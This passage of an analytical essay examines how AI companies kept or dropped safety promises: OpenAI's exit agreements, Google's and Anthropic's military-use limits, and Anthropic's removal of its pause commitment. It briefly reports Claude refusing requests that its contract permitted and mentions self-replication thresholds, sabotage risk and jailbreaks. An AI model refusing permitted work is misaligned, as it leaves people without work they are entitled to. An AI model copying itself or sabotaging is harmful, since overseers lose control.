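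Investors didn't seem put off. Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers' concerns* reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $150 billion, 74% more than earlier in 2024. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that it ended up raising $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The resignations may have lowered the valuation, but any such effect was small next to investors' enthusiasm for the business. Some investors may also have agreed with prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who thought fears of AI as a threat to humanity were overblown.

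Resignations can also weaken pressure on a company, because people who leave can no longer object in meetings or argue over budgets. Kokotajlo said that the people most focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized" at OpenAI, and each departure left fewer of them to resist the next decision. In October 2024, Miles Brundage, who led the company's AGI Readiness team, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding his team. In his farewell post, he wrote that credible safety commitments are hard to make and verify, which he thought encouraged companies to cut corners.

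Kokotajlo also told Goldman that the plan in 2022 had been to get voluntary commitments about dangerous thresholds and use them as a template for law. He called OpenAI's 2024 opposition to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan.

### The exit agreements

The compute shortfall might have become public sooner if OpenAI's staff had felt free to talk about it. In the week that Leike resigned, Piper reported in Vox that departing employees faced an agreement forbidding them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who broke it, could lose all of their vested equity.

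This gave OpenAI leverage over the people best placed to reveal a broken promise. Kahn writes that his sources on the compute promise insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. In the earlier model, the agreements lowered the chance that outsiders would detect a breach, which made every other promise less risky to break.

Altman apologised on 18 May. He said that he hadn't known about the provision, that he was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. On 22 May, Vox published leaked documents that raised doubts about his account. They included April 2023 papers for the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity. The papers bore Altman's signature and gave the holding company sweeping powers, according to Business Insider. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to claw back vested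 equity was "egregious and unusual".

Staff questioned Altman and other executives at a meeting the same day, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported. On Thursday, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing clauses, except where the obligation was mutual. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", according to a report carried on the NBC Los Angeles website. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, also apologised for the distress the terms had caused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

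OpenAI reversed its exit-agreement policy within about a week of Vox's first report, while the argument over compute continued for months without a clear result. One reason is that anyone could read the exit terms, so executives could dispute only who had known about them. The compute promise, by contrast, had several possible meanings, and the public evidence about it came from anonymous accounts of internal budgets.

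The exit terms also threatened far more people. An engineer with no interest in superintelligence might never notice how many chips the Superalignment team received, but would expect to leave OpenAI one day and keep the equity. Business Insider notes that start-up employees often accept lower starting salaries in return for equity that could be worth millions. If a company threatens to take back that equity, current staff and job applicants have reason to doubt that they will keep all of their pay.

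OpenAI also gave up little by making the change. If, as OpenAI said, it had never cancelled anyone's equity, dropping the threat cost it no money. It did lose a way to keep former employees quiet, but the threat was already becoming less useful as the terms became notorious. Honouring the compute promise, by contrast, would have meant giving safety researchers scarce chips that other teams wanted, quarter after quarter.

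Because all these factors pushed OpenAI in the same direction, we can't tell from this episode which mattered most. The timing probably helped too, since OpenAI was already dealing with Leike's criticism and a public dispute with the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had complained that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers.

### Asking for a right to warn

The reversal removed one threat but gave staff no general right to speak. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked for that right in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current ones all signed anonymously, which suggests they still didn't feel safe.

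They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share it with governments, and none to share it with the public. Until governments provide effective oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower protections help little, because they focus on illegal activity and many of these risks are not yet regulated. The same limit would apply to an employee reporting a broken compute promise, if no law required the company to keep it.

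The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate by interfering with vested economic benefits.
- They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
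- They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous channel first, once one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public.

OpenAI's May reversal had already met much of the first request. In July the five senators asked whether the company would also stop penalising critics in other ways, such as excluding them from "tender offers", the private sales in which employees can sell their equity. A former employee who keeps equity but could be barred from selling it still has a reason to stay quiet. OpenAI's reply repeated that it had never cancelled vested equity, which didn't answer the question.

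In a letter dated 1 July 2024, representatives of one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a formal complaint the whistleblowers had recently filed. They asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage employees or investors from raising concerns with regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter became public in mid-July, too late to explain OpenAI's reversal in May, though it gave the company another reason to stick to that reversal.

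In response to the complaint, another senator, Grassley (2024), asked OpenAI for copies of its revised agreements and for the number of employees who had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. Whistleblowers could ask the SEC to act on the exit agreements because it already had rules about such contracts, but they had no comparable rule to invoke over the missing compute. California's SB 53 has since given some AI company employees legal protection when they report serious risks.

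Current staff still worked under other restrictions. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. Brundage, who left in October, five months after OpenAI dropped the exit terms, also said the company had increasingly limited what he could say in published research.

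## Limits on military use: Google's withdrawal in 2025 and Anthropic's refusal in 2026

Google and Anthropic both promised to keep their AI out of certain military work, but only Anthropic has kept its promise. Google promised in 2018, after a staff protest, not to build AI for weapons, but withdrew the promise in February 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target by itself. The government responded by trying to cut off much of the company's business.

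These promises limit how people may use a model but don't require the company to slow down or stop building more capable ones, and neither company did. A company that refuses a use loses some sales, but it could lose its place among the leaders if it halted development. Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, in the same weeks as its refusal, so its firmness about military use is weak evidence of how it would treat a promise to stop.

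### Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that uses machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. The company said its software only flagged images for people to review. About 4,000 employees nonetheless signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology, and around a dozen employees resigned.

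In June 2018, Google told staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. Pichai then published AI principles in which Google promised, among other things, not to pursue weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance that violated international norms. It would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The protesters got most of what they wanted on Maven and part of the general policy they had asked for.

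Google gave up little money by agreeing. Executives told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, though leaked emails suggested that the company hoped it would eventually bring in as much as $250 million a year. Even that was about 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google could also let the contract expire without breaking an agreement with the Pentagon. The contract's small value probably influenced the decision at least as much as the number of employees who signed the petition.

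The pledge may have influenced Google's decision in October 2018 not to bid for a much larger Pentagon contract, a cloud deal worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also said it lacked the government certifications for parts of the job, so it might have stayed out anyway. Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

### Why the pledge did not last

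Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, revising its pledge rather than breaching it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer ruled out weapons.

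The president of the Alphabet Workers Union complained that Google had not consulted its employees or the public, and human rights groups condemned the change. About 300 Google DeepMind staff in London reportedly sought to join a union, partly because of the change, and a few resigned. Google did not restore the pledge.

Alphabet's shares fell by about 7% the next day, but this is not good evidence that investors were penalizing the company for dropping the pledge. They had other reasons to sell, because Alphabet had just reported disappointing cloud growth and announced plans for $75 billion of capital spending that year.

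Staff protest had become riskier in the intervening years. Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise the opposition to Maven, left in 2019 after accusing Google of retaliating against her for her activism. Later that year, Google dismissed four employees active in workplace organising. Google said they had broken data-security rules, but the employees said the company was punishing them for organising. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The company said all of them had taken part in disruptive activity.

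Protest had also become harder to organise. Someone interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that Google learned from Maven to "crack down on internal communication", closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. By May 2026, about a thousand Google staff had signed an open letter against military uses of their technology, roughly 0.5% of Alphabet's workforce of about 190,000. Nearly 5% of a workforce of about 85,000 had signed the Maven letter. The comparison is rough, because the 2026 letter was still open for signatures and some people may have supported it without daring to sign.

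Google's reasons for keeping the pledge had weakened in other ways. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Anthropic had begun supplying US defence agencies, so an engineer who objected to this work had fewer leading AI companies to move to. The government had also become a more valuable customer. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each.

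The protesters' target had also become less specific. In 2018 they could demand that Google drop a particular contract by a particular date. In 2025 Google only gave itself permission to take on such work later, so staff had no new weapons project to refuse to build. In terms of the earlier model, Google had more to gain from escaping its promise and less to lose by revising it. It isn't possible to say how much of the difference came from Google's treatment of protesters, but the company had clearly made it harder for them to repeat what they did in 2018.

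### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic allowed them some uses that it denied to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

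In autumn 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also said that AI made things possible in surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

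Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Hegseth said that if Anthropic still refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a company from supplying certain government systems. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions, which would mean treating Claude as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

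On 26 February, Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The military would keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement.

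More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic, which was seeking relief in court, estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". An injunction on 26 March blocked most of the measures before anyone could test that estimate.

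### The government's reasons

Officials argued that elected leaders and the military should decide how the country fights, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. This is a serious objection to private limits on military use, because voters can remove a president who abuses surveillance powers but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

The department also worried that Claude might fail when soldiers depended on it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had expected officials to call in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic later confirmed that it had no objection to that use, but a commander might reasonably not want a supplier to raise such questions during a war.

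In 2025, Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Training can make a model refuse requests that its contract permits, and outsiders can't easily tell from inspecting a model when it will do so. At the appeal hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas added that tests of the current model might reveal little about the next one, since "AI three months from now will be totally different", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

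These concerns give the Pentagon good reason to choose another supplier, or to stop its contractors from building Claude into military systems. They are a much weaker reason to forbid contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made a similar point at the hearing, saying that if the model didn't meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it.

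### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand.

Much of Lin's reasoning concerned the timing and consistency of the department's actions. The department had accepted the two limits for about two years while giving Anthropic high-level security clearance. It raised the supply-chain threat only after the dispute became public. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that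 it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term the department considered essential, not from the company's support for regulating AI. According to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

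Differences between the laws help to explain the two results:

| | Law at issue in California | Law at issue in Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose actions create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
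| Result | Lin struck down the designation | The appeals court upheld the designation |

The D.C. Circuit majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. It considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues that this turns a law against foreign sabotage into a way for the government to coerce its contractors. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. In an argument related to CCIA's, Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had meant the law for "nefarious actors" who work through deception.

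Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary idea of a supply-chain threat, but the majority's reading currently binds Anthropic. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

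Anthropic has therefore won back the right to sell to defence contractors for unrelated work, and to federal agencies willing to buy from it, unless the government gets Lin's ruling overturned on appeal. The Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Even before the appeals ruling, it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

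### Rival staff and customers

Employees at Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic even though it competes with their employers. An open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" urged both companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder counted 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI early on. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later put the total above 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later still reported nearly a thousand. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits on the company's Gemini models.

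OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon despite the letter, announcing it on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, described OpenAI as replacing Anthropic on work worth up to $200 million. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a memo to staff, Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

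Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal in early March. Kalinowski accepted that AI had a role in national security, but wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Kalinowski objected mainly to the process and expressed "deep respect" for Sam Altman and the team. OpenAI defended the agreement as "a workable path" for national security uses with clear limits, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

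Losing a senior leader presumably hurt the robotics team, but it did not threaten OpenAI's ability to supply the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had lost "at least one staffer" over the controversy. The company had far less reason to reconsider than its board had in 2023, when nearly the whole workforce threatened to leave.

Customers reacted faster. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose by 775% that day (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States the same day, and by Monday it led on all phone systems.

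The research on pollution suggested that customers do little when a company harms strangers. Here many customers acted even though ChatGPT worked as well as before. Perhaps American users saw themselves as possible targets of surveillance, and switching apps was easy. But the percentages compare one day with the day before, so they don't measure how many people stayed away. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) noted at the time that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear.

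### When keeping a promise brings the penalty

The usual argument for informal enforcement assumes that officials become less friendly when a company breaks a safety promise. Anthropic lost their goodwill because it kept one. In the earlier model, a penalty for keeping a promise, P, adds to G, the gain from escaping it. The company then keeps the promise only if:

G + P < min(cost of breach, cost of reinterpretation, cost of revision)

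For Anthropic, G included a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the penalty it feared was at least ten times as large. Anthropic still refused after Hegseth told it directly what would happen.

Anthropic's refusal has two likely explanations. One is that giving in would have hurt Anthropic more than refusing did, because staff and customers had chosen it for its caution. The company said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The other is that its leaders would have kept these limits even if refusing hurt the company more, because they thought the uses were wrong or dangerous. The episode doesn't provide enough evidence to tell these explanations apart, but a company with less committed leaders or staff might well have given in.

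Officials also disagreed among themselves. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, White House officials held talks with Amodei in April about Anthropic's new Mythos model, which the company described as "productive and constructive" discussions. The National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use the model. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from much of the penalty, but the appeals court let part of the penalty stand.

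Officials may therefore reward a company for holding back if they fear an AI accident, or punish it if they want the most capable system for a war. The appeals court's reasoning makes such punishment more likely to recur, because it lets the Pentagon exclude a company for refusing a contract term even if the company is free to argue its position in public. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and those suppliers have less reason to raise them after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

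## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, the day Pete Hegseth set Anthropic a deadline over its limits on military use, the company published a new RSP without its promise to pause. It then defended the military limits despite the threat of heavy losses. Anthropic dropped the promise before it ever had to choose between pausing and breaking it. The episode is therefore the closest test of whether informal enforcement can hold a company to a promise to pause.

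### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic's first RSP, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. Each level had rules for protecting a model against theft and for releasing it. Claude 2, then Anthropic's current model, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became too capable for the safety procedures it had ready. Scaling meant making AI more capable through more computing power or better algorithms.

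The policy also explained how a pause would begin and end. Anthropic would test its models every three months and each time their effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. The tests would trigger early, with an intended sixfold safety margin, so that a model couldn't become dangerous between tests. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training it and investigate. It could resume if the test proved too cautious. Otherwise, it first had to define the next safety level and put that level's security measures in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

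Anthropic itself called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement in which it welcomed the British government's support for such policies.

Under a narrow exception in the 2023 text, Anthropic could substantially loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. It expected most other changes to be incremental. In a footnote, Anthropic also ruled out judging its own models more leniently because other companies' models were dangerous too.

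GovAI notes that the clause became broader in the policy's second version, from October 2024. Earlier, only something like a rogue state could trigger it. By May 2025, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

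Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy in 2025. In March it dropped its promise to work out the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below, saying the promise added unnecessary complexity. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that process its models, arguing that such theft added little to the risks the standard was meant to address. It put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month.

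The May 2025 policy still contained an explicit promise to pause training, but only until ASL-3 security was ready. Once Anthropic considered that security in place, the promise could matter again only at the next set of thresholds, where safeguards would be far more expensive.

### What version 3.0 changed

Two of those thresholds concerned automated research. Anthropic had introduced the subject gradually and has redefined it several times since:

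| Version | Research-automation threshold | What Anthropic said it would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (September 2023) | None yet. An early guess at ASL-4 included models that would greatly boost a malicious AI programme | Define ASL-4 later, and pause if safeguards were not ready |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | AI R&D-4: fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case" on the risks from misaligned models |
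| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerates "effective scaling" | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states, and probably an affirmative case |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Security research, monitoring, behavioural tests and public reports |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, with a clarification that the progress of AI itself must double, not the productivity of researchers | The same |
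| 3.4 (July 2026) | Could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or a doubling of progress that looks likely to lead to further acceleration | The same |

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Under the old policy, it promised to keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level whether or not its competitors did the same, subject to the escape clause. It now promises less. For example, Anthropic will maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model is only a recommendation for the industry. As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if competitors didn't match it. It now starts from a lower standard, which it will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

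Anthropic had also promised to write an affirmative case when a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. This written argument would identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and explain how Anthropic had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed the entry-level researcher threshold and kept only the higher one. It recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety at the higher threshold, but does not commit Anthropic to making one.

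Anthropic's newest model was close to the lower threshold when the company removed that threshold. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which covered some of what an affirmative case would have. The rewrite had also been in progress for about a year, so the difficulty with Opus 4.6 can't have been what started it.

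Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for the pause commitment it had removed. Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it is going ahead. They can cover models that only Anthropic uses. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security and other safety work, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

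Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might find the higher safeguards impossible to achieve. Anthropic could have solved the last problem by defining those safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

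Later versions made smaller changes. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in situations its promises did not cover. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.0 had promised the unredacted reports to all staff with regular security clearance, but the current version, 3.4, promises them to only a group of at least 200 employees because some of the information is so sensitive. The rest of the cleared staff see a lightly redacted copy, so fewer people can check whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence.

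### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of RSPs in 2023, led the rewrite. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change the next month. He thought the old policy had design flaws and had always seen it as a first version to improve on. He did not think current models posed a high risk of catastrophe, or that the prospects for regulation had suddenly worsened.

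His main argument was that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably not make the world safer. Several competitors were not far behind, and he expected at least some of them to take advantage of a pause. They would find it easier to raise money and recruit, while Anthropic would lose influence over how the technology developed. He added that a call to slow down is more credible from a company that is in the lead.

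Karnofsky also did not expect a pause to work as an alarm. He described a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't yet convince others that it is high. The old plan relied on a company reaching a recognisable danger point and then being able to show governments the evidence. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that its models would help people make biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought Anthropic would have looked alarmist if it had stopped all development in the meantime.

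The safeguards for the next thresholds were also out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed hackers by then, unless the company paused, possibly for years, or restricted its work enough to have a similar effect.

He still thought Anthropic should pause in some circumstances even if nobody else did, and had described them in a private document. But those circumstances depended on things like the political situation and who would find the evidence convincing, and he didn't trust himself to turn them into a rule in advance.

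Karnofsky also argued that the policy would still motivate people without the threat of a pause. He cited Anthropic's work on blocking jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. This took cooperation from research and product teams, from staff who dealt with complaints and requests for exemptions, and from other companies that host Claude. He believed Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the RSP. The policy had made it a public goal with the leadership's support, so anyone who got in the way faced friction. He expected much the same under the new policy, because if Anthropic missed a goal, "the company will be embarrassed, leadership will be annoyed" and performance reviews would reflect it.

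He thought this worked best for goals that were ambitious but achievable. Preparation for ASL-4 had lacked the urgency of the earlier work because its goals were so daunting that staff could only try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope for more time. He compared this to running, where he is faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record.

Karnofsky's inside account supports the idea that embarrassment can enforce a promise, but only for work the company could do without a major sacrifice. Anthropic did not have to give up its next model to block jailbreaks, and Karnofsky was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort.

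He also considered leaving the old text in place until Anthropic needed to use the escape clause. He decided against this partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow. He also feared that nobody would react when Anthropic used the clause, and that other companies would conclude they could drop such promises whenever keeping them became inconvenient.

### How a costly promise can distort a test

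Karnofsky also objected that the old policy put pressure on the people who decided whether a model was dangerous. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or stop, which would have greatly harmed the company and, he thought, done little for the public. He wrote of an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". There was similar pressure to say that safeguards were on track. He had felt the pressure himself, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

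An if-then promise is only as reliable as the judgement that triggers it. Suppose a company's researchers think there is a 60% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means publishing a report, the company loses little by assuming the worst. If crossing it means a year without new models, managers have a strong reason to ask for another test, question the method or wait for better evidence. They can delay the decision in these ways without anyone lying. A company can reinterpret its test results as well as the wording of its promise, and outsiders would find this even harder to prove.

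To prevent this, the old policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic did so with ASL-3, when the evidence was unclear and the safeguards were practical. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided how much evidence was enough, so the rule could not remove the pressure in cases where safeguards were impractical.

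In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its research-automation threshold, based on what it expected from future models. By then, its policy no longer required it to stop. This fits Karnofsky's account. The nearest equivalent threshold in the 2025 policy required at least ASL-4 security, which Karnofsky had said Anthropic couldn't achieve in time without pausing or something close to it. Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion under the old policy, or used the escape clause, but it would have had much more to lose by saying it had met the threshold. The pause commitment it removed in February might therefore have taken effect within nine months.

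An alternative to removing the consequence is to have an independent body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. This could address the pressure that arises when the company that would bear the losses from a pause makes that decision itself. Karnofsky supported outside review but called it high-stakes and experimental. Few organisations had both the expertise and the independence, and Anthropic would have little recourse if a reviewer published an unreasonable judgement based on confidential evidence. Version 3.0 therefore requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. Even in those cases, Anthropic still makes the decision, and the reviewers' role is limited to commenting.

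Removing the pause commitment makes it easier for Anthropic to be honest about risk, but it also has a drawback. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have spurred others to act. A report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptably high but defended going ahead would not have the same effect.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

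The policy had always allowed for amendments, and critics mostly accepted that Anthropic had revised it openly. But they complained that Anthropic's staff had spent two years telling people the policy was much more binding than it was.

Oliver Habryka, who had called the first RSP a big IOU, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some of them said that Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models against state-backed hackers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, collected these remarks and much of the rest of the argument in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

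Habryka's best-documented example was a 2023 comment by Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft the policy. Someone had complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause commitment, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would one day force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, which stood at about 0% by April 2026.

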